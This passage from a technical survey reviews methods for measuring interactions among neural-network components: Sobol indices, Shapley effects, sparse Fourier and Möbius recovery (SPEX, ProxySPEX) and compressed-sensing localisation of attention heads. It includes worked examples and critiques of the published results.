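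The sampling scheme can also fail when inputs are dependent. If two learned features are never active together, the second has only one possible value whenever the first is active, so it can't be redrawn. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) compares two ways of redrawing a dependent input. Drawing it from values compatible with the other inputs keeps the data realistic, but an input that the function uses can then get a total index of zero. Drawing it independently avoids this problem but produces combinations that the model may never encounter, and the indices no longer add up to the mean dimension.

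One repair is to use the generalised ANOVA decomposition of Charles Stone and Giles Hooker, in which each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs. Terms for unrelated sets may still be correlated. Under this decomposition, x₁ + x₂ in the example above has no pair term. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit set of basis functions for the decomposition, so it can be computed by estimating coefficients. The result requires continuous inputs within a bounded box and a probability density that stays above some positive constant, which rules out features that never occur together. Owen and Prieur also object that the resulting importance scores can be negative, which would rank an input that has no effect on the function above one that does.

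Some researchers prefer Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley value to the variance that each set of inputs explains. These effects are never negative, always add up to Var(f), and require no condition on the density. When the inputs are independent, they divide each V_K equally among the inputs in K, so an input's score lies between its first-order and total indices. But Shapley effects don't measure interaction. Iooss (2017) explains in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that they divide up what a group of inputs contributes jointly, whether it comes from interaction or from correlation. For example, if f = x₁ and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.8, then x₂ gets 0.32 of the variance even though f doesn't use it. An attention head that later layers ignore could get credit in the same way.

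### Sobol indices in neural networks

Most applications concern a network's inputs. Hoyt and Owen studied a digit classifier with 784 pixels and found mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0 for the ten scores that enter its final softmax. At a mean dimension of 2.0, interactions among 100 or more pixels can account for at most about 1% of the variance. However, they drew each pixel independently, which produces images unlike real digits.

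For photographs, Fel and colleagues divided each image into 121 regions and used N = 32, which takes 3,936 forward passes. They tested each ranking of the regions by removing the top-ranked ones first and measuring how quickly a classifier's confidence fell. On ResNet50V2, the total indices scored 0.121 (lower is better), compared with 0.127 for RISE, a random-masking method that used 8,000 passes, and 0.235 for a random order.

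Some work applies Sobol indices inside the network. *CRAFT* (2022), for image classifiers, and *COCKATIEL* (2023), for text classifiers, break a layer's activations into a small number of concepts, mask the concepts at random and rank them by total index. *FACE* (2025) ranks its concepts in the same way. These concepts are internal components in the sense used here, but a total index alone doesn't show how much of a concept's importance comes from interactions.

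In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) studied which weights' errors matter most in networks on simulated analog hardware, which stores each weight with a random error. They couldn't set individual errors, so they used random samples to estimate only first-order indices, not total indices.

| Network | Weights | Samples | Weights above the noise cut-off | Sum of their first-order shares |
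|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite event detector | 10,696 | 50,000 | 209 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 image classifier | 174,128 | 750,000 | 1,205 | 0.28 |

The missing 72% in the image classifier could come largely from the individual effects of weights that were screened out, although Portone and colleagues think substantial interactions are likely. About 173,000 weights fell below the cut-off of 4.84 × 10⁻⁵. If each had a share of just 4 × 10⁻⁶, they would account for nearly all of the missing variance without any interaction. In a test function with 1,000 inputs and a true first-order sum of 0.35, the same screening rule retained only 0.15 with 10,000 samples.

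*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) studies the components closest to those in this report. It divides GPT-2 small into 24 blocks, one attention block and one MLP block per layer, and replaces each block's output at the last token with that block's output on another prompt. A block's index is the mean squared change in the score over 500 prompt pairs, divided by twice the variance of the score across prompts. On a factual recall task, the first MLP block had the highest index, about 0.18, while three standard importance methods ranked it between 9th and 13th.

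The formula matches the one for a total index, which assumes independent inputs, but the outputs of different blocks depend on each other. Guo and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity that grows with this dependence, and they discard any index above 1, since a true share can't exceed 1. That check caught 3 of 72 cases, but it can't detect smaller errors, such as an index of 0.18 that should be 0.10. They report no first-order indices, so their results rank the blocks without showing how much any of them interacts.

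## Recovering a few strong interactions with Fourier and Möbius transforms

Sobol indices measure how strongly a component interacts but don't identify which others it interacts with, and testing every candidate set soon takes too many runs. If only a few interactions are strong, a researcher can find them without listing the candidates. Kang and colleagues connect this problem to group testing, which Robert Dorfman described in 1943 as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from many soldiers and tests the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in it, so if few soldiers are infected, screening takes far fewer tests than there are soldiers.

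Here the items to screen are the 2^n coefficients of a Fourier or Möbius expansion, and the masks pool them. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which coefficients are large, only that few are.

### A small example with six components

Suppose a model has six components, and its response has only three non-zero Fourier coefficients, F({2}) = 4, F({1,5}) = 2 and F({3,4}) = −1. The researcher does not know the coefficients and can only choose masks and measure the responses.

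We put components 1, 2 and 3 in group A and components 4, 5 and 6 in group B, and keep or ablate each group as a block. This gives four masks. The response is 5 with both groups ablated, −5 with only A kept, 3 with only B kept and −3 with both kept.

The sign of a Fourier term depends on whether an odd or even number of the set's members are intact. If two sets both have an odd number of members in A and an odd number in B, their terms change sign together under all four masks, so the four responses determine only the sum of their coefficients. All 64 coefficients fall into four bins in this way, and a small Fourier transform of the responses gives each bin's total. For sets with an odd number of members in A and an even number in B, the total is (5 + 5 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4.

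| Members in A | Members in B | Bin total | Non-zero sets inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | none |
| odd | even | 4 | {2} |
| even | odd | 0 | none |
| odd | odd | 1 | {1,5} and {3,4} |

The totals don't show which sets produced them. To find out, the researcher repeats the four masks with one component switched to its opposite state throughout. This shift reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains that component and leaves the others alone. Shifting each component in turn gives these totals for the two non-empty bins:

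| Bin | No shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| odd in A, even in B | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| odd in A, odd in B | 1 | −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

In the top row, the total keeps its size and changes sign only for component 2, so the bin contains {2} alone, with a coefficient of 4. In the bottom row, the size also changes, which can't happen with a single coefficient, so at least two sets share the bin.

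A different grouping separates them. Let A be {1,2} and B be {3,6}, with components 4 and 5 ablated except when a shift switches them on. Now {3,4} is alone in a bin with total −1, and the shifts identify it. The set {1,5} shares a bin with {2}, so it isn't alone under either grouping. But the researcher already knows that F({2}) = 4, and subtracting this from the bin's total of 6 leaves 2. This remainder changes sign under the shifts for components 1 and 5, which identifies the set as {1,5}. The subtraction is called peeling.

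The scheme uses two groupings, with four masks per grouping and seven versions of each mask, for a total of 56 runs. This is only slightly fewer than the 64 possible masks. If the groupings still separate the sets, 100 components would take 808 runs, compared with about 10^30 possible masks.

Interactions among few components need fewer shifts. A shift that switches half the components at once shows whether a set has an odd number of members in that half. If every set has one member, about log₂ n such shifts identify that member, as in a binary search. Sets of up to t members need about t log₂ n shifts.

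### What the sparse Möbius transform guarantees

Kang and colleagues' sparse Möbius transform follows the same steps in the Möbius expansion. Ablating a component there deletes every coefficient whose set contains it, rather than changing signs, so the total of a bin with a single set either stays the same or drops to zero. The transform bins sets by whether they contain any component from each group, rather than by whether they contain an odd or even number of them.

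Kang and colleagues prove two recovery theorems. O(·) gives the growth rate for large n and leaves out constant factors.

| | Interactions of any order | Order at most t |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the K non-zero sets | Uniformly random among all 2^n sets | Uniformly random among sets of at most t members |
| Limits on growth | K at most about 2^(n/3) | K polynomial in n, t at most about n^0.409 |
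| Masks | O(Kn) | O(Kt log n) |
| Computing time | O(Kn²) | O(K) times a polynomial in n |
| Noise | None | None, or Gaussian noise if all non-zero coefficients have the same size |
| Chance of failure | O(1/K) | O(1/K) |

No mask depends on an earlier answer, so all the runs can go in parallel.

The assumption of random locations is the hardest to accept for neural networks. A set drawn at random from all 2^n contains about half the components, far more than a pair of attention heads. Limiting the order only partly helps, because the largest sets allowed still far outnumber the smaller ones. Among the sets of at most three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 98% are triples, so the theorem describes a model with hardly any single-head effects. Real interactions also overlap. Kang and colleagues point out that words with strong pair interactions tend to appear together in important triples, and suggest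 that a more specific algorithm could exploit this.

Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, drop the random-location assumption by choosing each mask based on earlier results. The intact model's response is the sum of all Möbius coefficients. Ablating some components removes the coefficients whose sets include any of them, which splits the sum in two. The algorithm discards any part that sums to zero and keeps splitting the rest until a part can contain only one set. It then subtracts that set's coefficient and looks for the next one. This takes O(Kt log(n/t)) runs, and Erginbas and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can reduce the worst-case number by more than a factor of about log K.

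The runs must be done largely one after another, and their results must be exact. The algorithm also requires that non-zero coefficients never cancel within a part, because it discards those that do. Redundant components violate this requirement. In the two-component OR model, m({1}) = 1 and m({1,2}) = −1, so the coefficients of the sets containing component 1 sum to zero, which means that removing component 1 does no harm. The algorithm discards both sets and returns a model in which only component 2 matters. Building the expansion from the intact model would fix this case, but components in series would then cancel instead. A researcher looking for backup heads therefore can't rely on the guarantee.

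### Why noise grows in one basis and shrinks in the other

If each response has an independent error of σ, a Möbius coefficient of order k has an error of 2^(k/2) σ, like any other interaction of that order. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average, so its error shrinks as the number of masks grows. With 256 masks in a grouping, each Fourier bin total has an error of σ/16, while the Möbius bin totals have errors between σ and 16σ, depending on how many responses each one combines.

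This comparison somewhat overstates the Fourier basis's advantage, because its coefficients are smaller too (¼ instead of 1 for the two-component AND). The Fourier basis still does better in most bins, and much better in the worst ones.

On fixed prompts, most of this "noise" comes from the many weak coefficients that a sparse method treats as zero, rather than from random error. Kang and colleagues' theorem allows for noise, but it assumes that noise of equal size is added to every bin after the transform, so it doesn't account for how the transform itself amplifies noise.

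Random masks don't solve the problem with the Möbius basis either. Erginbas and colleagues consider a set of d components and the same set with one component removed. Only a mask that keeps the smaller set and ablates the extra component can distinguish the two. If each component is kept with probability p, a mask does this with probability p^(d−1)(1 − p), and the correlation between the two terms is √p. Standard recovery theorems need a low correlation and therefore a low p, but a low p makes these masks rare. At p = 0.16, the correlation is 0.4, and for d = 5 only about one mask in 1,800 separates the two sets.

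### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, moved the search to the Fourier basis, reporting that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice because of amplified noise. SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, works as follows:

1. Draw C = 3 random groupings, each with b = 8 groups that may overlap. Each grouping has 2^8 = 256 masks and 256 bins.
2. Repeat every mask with about t log₂ n shifts, where t = 5. The shifts come from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code once common in digital communications.
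3. Read the signs in each bin as a garbled message that spells out a set, and let the code's decoder correct the errors.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from its bin in all three groupings, and decode again until nothing new appears.

The basic decoder is certain to succeed if the size of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair but none for a set of five. SPEX improves on this by also trying alternative readings of the least certain signs.

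The number of masks is about C·2^b·t·log₂ n, which gives 38,000 for 1,000 inputs. The published design for that size has 43,008 because the codes come in fixed lengths. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the design would have 31,488 masks, which would take about five hours and cost about $10 at the speed assumed in the cost table. Measuring all head pairs in the intact model takes a third as many masks, but measuring all sets of up to five heads would take about 500 million.

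SPEX has not been proven to find the largest coefficients, and Kang and colleagues leave the theory to future work. They derived SPEX from a published sparse Fourier algorithm, which they report failed on every problem in their paper until they modified it.

The SPEX experiments masked words or sentences in the input and measured R² on 10,000 random masks per example. The sentiment task used a small classifier, DistilBERT, on film reviews. For the question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, the score was how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to repeat its original answer. The additive regression in the table has one term per word or sentence.

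| Task and input length | SPEX | Additive regression | Regression with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

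SPEX beats the additive model in every row, so interactions matter for these responses. Its lead over a plain regression with all pairs is much smaller, and on medium-length HotpotQA inputs the regression does slightly better. SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs when there are too many pairs to list. The 0.87 for the shortest HotpotQA inputs is less impressive than it looks, because the design for 12 to 36 inputs uses 21,504 masks and 15 sentences have only 32,768 possible masks.

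SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, had a negative R² on most of these inputs, falling to −17 on the longest reviews. Shapley values are designed to add up to the total effect, not to predict responses to random masks, so this result is little evidence against SHAP, and the additive regression is the fairer baseline.

On the longest reviews, SPEX found 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words. Most words therefore have no coefficient and do not affect the surrogate's output.

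HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's top interactions contained more of these sentences than the top interactions from third-order Shapley and Banzhaf indices. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three labelled sentences. Sanchez and Yu (2026) object in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that the labels are flat sets, not interactions. Yu also co-wrote the SPEX paper. The score doesn't test for interactions either, since a method that returned only single labelled sentences would get a perfect score.

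### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy assumption

SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs, which is too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduce the number by assuming that the response is hierarchical as well as sparse. In a hierarchical response, when three components interact strongly, some of the pairs and single components among them also have strong coefficients.

To test this, they ran SPEX on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until it reached an R² above 0.9, and took the k largest coefficients. For each coefficient's set, they removed one member at a time and counted how often the smaller set was also among the top k. The average was above 80% for every k they tried.

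This figure overstates the support for the hypothesis. The only smaller subset of a single component is the empty set, which is nearly always among the top coefficients, so single effects score close to 100% automatically. If 60% of the top coefficients were single effects, the interactions would need to score only 50% to bring the average to 80%. A different measure gives better support, since nearly all the top sets could be built up one member at a time without leaving the top k. A much stricter test, which requires every subset to be in the top k, gave lower rates as k grew.

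ProxySPEX exploits hierarchy with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. A tree splits the masks by the state of one component, then splits each branch by another, using the split that most improves its predictions each time. It can therefore easily find an interacting pair if one of the two components improves predictions on its own.

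The method draws masks at random, fits the trees to the responses, and converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients. The conversion starts at the leaves, where the prediction is a constant. At a split on component i, let v₀ be a set's coefficient in the branch where i is ablated, and v₁ its coefficient in the branch where i is intact. The set gets the coefficient (v₀ + v₁)/2, and the same set with i added gets (v₀ − v₁)/2. For a tree that computes the two-component AND, this gives ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for each component and ¼ for the pair, which matches the formula for F. ProxySPEX then keeps only the largest coefficients. On the sentiment and captioning tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of using all of them.

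Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, an additive regression that sets weak effects to zero, using 2 to 8 times n log₂ n masks. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher, and the gap widened with more masks as LASSO's R² levelled off. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs, but because fitting the trees also takes time, the total speed-up was about 3-fold for DistilBERT and 5-fold for the image model CLIP.

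For 144 heads, the same budgets would come to about 2,100 to 8,300 masks, fewer than are needed to ablate every pair. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, and the section on heads and other components covers that work.

### Limits on predicting every mask

R² measures the surrogate's average accuracy over random masks. An engineer who wants to prune a model needs the surrogate to be accurate at particular masks, and an optimiser will tend to pick masks where the surrogate overestimates the pruned model's performance.

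van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, work out how many runs it takes to predict every response to within ε. They assume that responses lie between −1 and 1 and that noise, if present, has standard deviation about σ. The table leaves out constant factors and the term for the chance of failure.

| What is known about the response | Exact answers | Noisy answers |
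|---|---|---|
| No Fourier coefficient above order d | n^d | (σ²/ε²) n^(d+1) |
| At most K non-zero Fourier coefficients, K ≤ n | about nK | (σ²/ε²) nK² |

Choosing masks adaptively doesn't improve the noisy rates. In the exact case, if the response has only single effects and pairs, a deterministic method needs as many masks as there are coefficients (10,441 for GPT-2's heads), and a randomised one needs at least half that many. So if we know only that heads interact in pairs, no design can guarantee every prediction from a few hundred masks.

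Accuracy on average requires far fewer masks. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili had shown that for a fixed maximum order, a number of random masks proportional to log n is enough. The two results don't conflict, since a surrogate can be accurate on most masks and badly wrong on a few. The bounds also don't rule out the Möbius results above, which assume that the response is both sparse and low-order.

van Doornmalen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a response equal to the average state of n components, counting +1 for intact and −1 for ablated. Take n = 144. A surrogate can have a root-mean-square error of only 0.1 and still get the direction of every effect wrong, so maximising it ablates everything, the worst possible choice. The response itself varies by only 0.083 across random masks, however, so this surrogate has an R² of −0.44 and a held-out test would expose it. With a good R² the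 risk is smaller but remains, and the remedy is to run the model on the chosen mask before trusting the prediction.

### When sparsity or hierarchy fails

Peeling can start only if some coefficients are alone in their bins. With 256 coefficients of similar size spread at random over 256 bins, each coefficient has a 37% chance of being alone in a given grouping and a 75% chance of being alone in at least one of three. With 2,560 coefficients, the expected number of lone coefficients across all three groupings is less than one, so the algorithm usually has nothing to subtract. More bins would help, but the number of masks grows in proportion to the number of bins.

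Sparsity can also fail because of the choice of basis. Erginbas and colleagues note that an AND of d components has 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients, so ten components in series need 1,024 Fourier terms but only one Möbius term. The reverse holds for parity, which needs few Fourier terms but exponentially many Möbius terms. The section on AND-OR interactions covers whether trained networks are sparse in any such basis.

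Redundancy among many components is especially hard to detect with these masks. Suppose eleven heads were perfectly redundant, as the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small would be if each could do the whole job. Every non-empty subset of the eleven would have a Fourier coefficient of −1/2,048, so the response would be perfectly hierarchical but not at all sparse. Only one random mask in 2,048 ablates all eleven heads, so a sample of 5,000 would include two or three such masks. If other components also affect the output, a surrogate that missed the redundancy would have almost the same R² as one that captured it.

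A pure parity violates the hierarchy assumption instead. Suppose the response is +1 when an even number of five particular components are intact and −1 when an odd number are. This function is extremely sparse, with a single non-zero Fourier coefficient. But as with three-way XOR, no smaller set of the five has any effect on average, so an additive model has an R² of zero. Splitting a tree on one of the five doesn't improve its fit until it has already split on the other four, so in a model with 100 components the splitting criterion doesn't favor these five over the other 95.

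Butler and colleagues confirmed this with a sum of ten random five-way parities, which boosted trees fitted poorly. When they added coefficients for all the subsets, boosted trees far outperformed LASSO, random forests and neural networks. SPEX doesn't need the subsets to have coefficients, because a lone five-way parity falls in a bin by itself and the signs identify it. With t = 5, however, the basic decoder no longer guarantees recovery if even one sign is wrong. If ProxySPEX has a low held-out R², running SPEX's larger design can therefore show whether the trees missed a sparse response. If SPEX also fails, the response may have too many coefficients, or interactions of too high an order, for either method.

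## Trying sparse recovery on attention heads and other components

Most experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX mask words or sentences in a prompt. Internal components are harder to study this way because each mask has to be tested on many prompts, and ablating half of the attention heads can break the model. So far, researchers have either restricted the search to a few layers or estimated only the effects of individual components.

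### ProxySPEX on attention heads

Butler and colleagues ran ProxySPEX on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They studied three groups of adjacent layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32) separately, with 96 heads in each group. For each group they drew 5,000 random masks, each of which zero-ablated about half the heads, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions under each mask. Each mask took about 1.7 seconds to evaluate on one H100 GPU, so each group took about two and a half hours and cost about $5 at the price assumed earlier.

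Ablating each of the 96 heads and each of the 4,560 pairs in the intact model takes 4,657 masks, including one that ablates nothing, so using 5,000 random masks doesn't reduce the number needed for pairs. But the random masks give estimates of interactions averaged over many states of the other heads, and they also cover larger sets, including 142,880 triples.

Butler and colleagues then used the fitted surrogate to prune heads. An integer program found the set of a given size with the highest predicted accuracy. They compared it with the set chosen by LASSO, the additive regression, and the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. On 111 held-out questions, ProxySPEX's choice was more accurate than both in every layer group and at all three pruning levels. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, add that pruning can even raise accuracy on the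 task. With 111 questions, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of almost 4 points, so a small gap in any one comparison is weak evidence. ProxySPEX's consistent advantage across the nine comparisons is better evidence, although they all use the same questions.

Butler and colleagues also used the surrogate to locate the interactions. They squared its Fourier coefficients and divided the total among single heads, sets of heads within one layer and sets that span layers. Single heads dominated in the early layers. Interactions accounted for a larger share in the later layers, and most of that share came from heads in the same layer, even though only 1,488 of the 4,560 pairs of heads lie within a layer.

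Part of that within-layer share may come from the ablation procedure. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate, doubling their output if half were gone. Suppose a layer has two heads that each add 1 to the score. The score is 2 with both heads present, 1 × 2 = 2 with one, and 0 with neither, so rescaling makes an additive layer behave like an OR gate. The same rescaling applies at every depth, so it probably doesn't explain why interactions grow in later layers, but it makes their absolute size hard to interpret. Accuracy adds another nonlinearity because an answer changes only when one option overtakes another.

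The breakdown also describes the surrogate, which Butler and colleagues evaluated through pruning rather than held-out R² on the head masks. They warn that if the trees fit poorly, the interactions may not represent the model. Because they varied three adjacent layers at a time, the results give no information about interactions between layers farther apart, such as 2 and 31.

### Locating a capability with an additive fit

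Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, set out to find the few heads that a capability depends on, without measuring interactions. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from a much smaller set of measurements, provided that most of the numbers are near zero. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw masks that each zero-ablate between 1% and 5% of the model's heads, arranged so that every head is ablated about equally often.
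2. Measure the model's score under each mask, typically on 100 questions.
3. Fit a LASSO with one coefficient per head.
4. Select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The method assumes that only a few heads matter (sparsity) and that the effect of ablating several heads is roughly the sum of their individual effects (additivity). It treats any interaction between heads as noise. The theory suggests that finding k important heads among N takes a number of masks proportional to k log(N/k). For 5 heads out of 1,024, this expression is about 27, before multiplying by a constant factor.

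Bair and colleagues compared the fit with two exhaustive searches on Llama-3.1-8B. The first ablates each head once and takes the five whose removal does the most damage. The second, a greedy search, removes the most damaging head, tests all the others again, and repeats until it has five. The table gives the drop in task score, in percentage points, after ablating the selected heads.

| Task | Greedy, 5,120 masks | Each head once, 1,024 masks | Additive fit | Masks for the fit |
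|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 100 |
| Python coding (MBPP) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 200 |
| Swearing on request | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 200 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 100 |

The fit used a fifth to a tenth as many masks as ablating each head once and, in the best case, about a fiftieth as many as the greedy search. The selected heads were fairly specific, since ablating them lowered scores on general benchmarks by only a few points.

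The saving is smaller for a new task. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three ablation rates and keeping the setting whose selected heads do the most damage when ablated. If each setting gets its own masks, that search takes 1,800 masks, more than it would take to ablate each head once. The 48.4 for maths also looks like the result of a favourable run, because the average over three seeds was 40.6 with 100 masks and 52.4 with 300.

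### Whether the effects of heads add up

Bair and colleagues justify assuming additivity by the method's success in finding important heads. This is weak support, because a fit can rank the strongest heads correctly even when their effects don't add. The masks also contain almost no information about pairs. With 100 masks that each ablate 2% of heads, only 0.04 masks on average ablate both heads in a given pair.

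Their other results show that additivity fails in several places. If effects added exactly, the two exhaustive searches would choose the same heads, because removing one head wouldn't change the ranking of the rest. The searches agree on three of five heads for maths but only one of five for swearing, and the greedy choice does more damage on all four tasks. Ties or different question samples could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not the 28-point gap on swearing.

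A stronger case involves the heads that Bair and colleagues call universal, which many tasks depend on and which they filter out of the results. The intact model scores 78.5% on GSM8K. Ablating L1H29 lowers accuracy by 77.3 points, and ablating L1H31 lowers it by 77.2. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so ablating both can lower it by at most 78.5 points, and their interaction must be −76.0 or lower.

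The two main maths heads probably also interact. Ablating L15H13 and L16H21 together lowers the score by about 35 points. Ablating only the first head selected by the fit, apparently L15H13, lowers it by 28.1, and L16H21 ranked even higher in the search that ablated each head once. If the effects added, ablating both would lower the score by around 56 points, so the interaction is roughly −21. Earlier research found that L16H21 attends to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second, which fits the AND pattern, since addition requires both numbers.

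Additivity therefore describes these heads poorly, but an additive fit still works for ranking them, because sparse masks rarely ablate two important heads at once. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reuses the method with 200 masks on 1,152 heads and describes the additive fit as a ranking heuristic that doesn't assume the heads are independent.

Bair and colleagues also found that their method with 300 masks reduced maths performance about as much as ProxySPEX did with 500. Their search covered all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX covered only the 96 in layers 14–16. Finding two dominant heads evidently doesn't require modelling interactions. The comparison doesn't test how well either method measures interactions, and 500 masks is a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues used for a group of 96 heads.

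Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, provides a separate check on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke first ablated heads directly to find five-head sets that mattered for tasks such as arithmetic and dates, then tried to recover those sets from random masks. One design used 256 masks, each ablating 32 heads, and a follow-up used 1,024 masks, each ablating 8. The sparse fit recovered the dominant arithmetic head in Qwen2.5-7B and the top head for digit questions in Llama-3-8B, but it missed some of the five-head sets.

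Quirke also measured all 31 non-empty subsets of each selected set. Together with the intact run, these measurements determine every interaction within the set exactly. In some sets the effect came mainly from one head, while in others it came from several heads together. An additive fit is most likely to go wrong on the second kind, but heads could also have been missed because there were too few masks or because ablating many heads at once did too much damage.

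### A test with a known answer

When sparse recovery fails on a trained model, it is hard to tell why. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) therefore planted four known effects in an artificial response function with 64 components: two single effects, one pair whose members do nothing on their own, and one pair that imitates redundancy. These are the only real effects among 2,080 candidates, one for each of the 64 components and one for each of the 2,016 pairs.

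Each run changes several components at once, by amounts a_i, and returns one number:

response = Σ a_i x_i + Σ over pairs of a_i a_j Γ_ij + error

Here x_i is the effect of component i and Γ_ij is the interaction between components i and j. The researcher knows the amounts a_i and has to find x and Γ. Erramilli gave the regression one column for each a_i and one for each product a_i a_j, then fitted it with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds the most useful column at each step.

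Erramilli tested what happens when the regression lacks the pair columns it needs, using 256 nearly noise-free runs so that too little data was unlikely to explain a failure. With those columns, the fit predicted held-out runs almost perfectly at the larger of two intervention sizes. Every method without them had a held-out R² below 0.5, including patching one component at a time, an additive sparse fit, and attribution patching with or without corrections to its scale. More data can't fix this, because if each a_i is +1 or −1 at random, a pair term is a two-way parity, which an additive model can't predict.

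Erramilli then kept the pair columns and reduced the number of runs. Recovery counted as successful if held-out R² reached 0.95 and the fit found at least 99% of the real pairs. Successful recovery took 64 runs for the smaller interventions and 72 for the larger ones, compared with 2,016 to test every pair. Results were erratic with fewer runs. The rule of thumb k log(N/k) gives about 25 runs, so the fit needed nearly three times as many even under ideal conditions.

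Hessian-vector products (HVPs), which measure how the gradient changes along a chosen direction, met the same standard with 12 queries for smaller interventions and 24 for larger ones, plus one backward pass for the single effects. Comparing these counts with 2,016 overstates the saving, because each HVP returns 64 numbers, one per component, while an ordinary run returns one. One HVP per component would give every pairwise interaction exactly, so the saving is from 64 queries to 12 or 24.

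Finding the pairs was easier than predicting the response. HVPs alone identified the right pairs but had an R² of only 0.36 or 0.60, because they leave out the single effects. With 96 ordinary runs and added noise, the fit could find the pairs at four or five times the noise level at which it could still predict new responses well.

### When two terms look identical

Even with the right terms and plenty of runs, the masks may make it impossible to tell one term from another, a problem called aliasing. Suppose a researcher never ablates component 1 without also ablating component 2. Each row below is a mask, with 1 for ablated, and the regression uses the two middle columns.

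| Mask | Component 1 ablated | Components 1 and 2 both ablated | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: neither ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training: only 2 ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training: both ablated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Held out: only 1 ablated | 1 | 0 | ? |

On the training masks, the columns for component 1 and for the pair are identical. A single effect of 1 for component 1 fits perfectly, and so does a pair interaction of 1 with no single effects, or any split that assigns w to the single effect and 1 − w to the interaction. Repeating these masks on more prompts makes the measured drops more precise but leaves the columns identical.

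The held-out mask separates the two explanations, because the single effect predicts a drop of 1 and the pair interaction predicts no drop. By contrast, no further run can determine how to divide a joint effect between two components. But the held-out mask has to break the pattern in the training masks. If the researcher draws new masks under the same restriction, both explanations pass the test.

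Erramilli gave a component with no effect the same training pattern as one with a real effect, and found that independent held-out masks suppressed the false positive. Erramilli left to future work a harder test in which a false pair mimics a real pair.

Aliasing can also affect single heads in very sparse designs. Bair and colleagues' maths design has 100 masks, and each of the 1,024 heads is missing from about two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs of masks, so if the pairs are chosen at random, about 106 pairs of heads will have identical columns, and nearly a fifth of heads will share a column with at least one other head. A regression can't separate the effects of heads with identical columns, which may be one reason why the 100-mask fit recovered on average only a third of the top five heads from the single-ablation search. Ablating each selected head alone would identify the wrongly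 selected ones and take five more masks.

The causes of failure leave different traces:

| Problem | Fit on training masks | Similar new masks | Masks that break the pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing terms | Poor, given enough masks | Poor | Poor | Add pair terms |
| Too few runs | Good | Poor | Poor | Run more masks |
| Aliasing | Good | Good | Poor | Change the design |

### How far the planted result carries over

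The planted test shows that a sparse fit can find a few pairs among 2,080 terms when the response is exactly quadratic, the correct terms are among the candidates and only four of them matter. Erramilli acknowledges that natural mechanisms may not be sparse and may not match the chosen components. The HVP result depends even more on the set-up, because converting local curvature into the effect of a full-sized intervention is exact only when the response is quadratic.

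Real responses probably need more terms, and the reduction in masks shrinks quickly as the number of terms grows. The 96 heads in one of Butler and colleagues' groups have 4,656 single and pair terms. If 200 of these terms mattered, about the number ProxySPEX kept on the word-masking tasks, k log(N/k) would be about 630. Multiplying by the factor of nearly three from the planted test gives roughly 1,700 masks, compared with 4,657 for ablating every pair. The reduction would then be less than threefold, down from thirtyfold. This is a loose extrapolation, and it ignores interactions of three or more heads.

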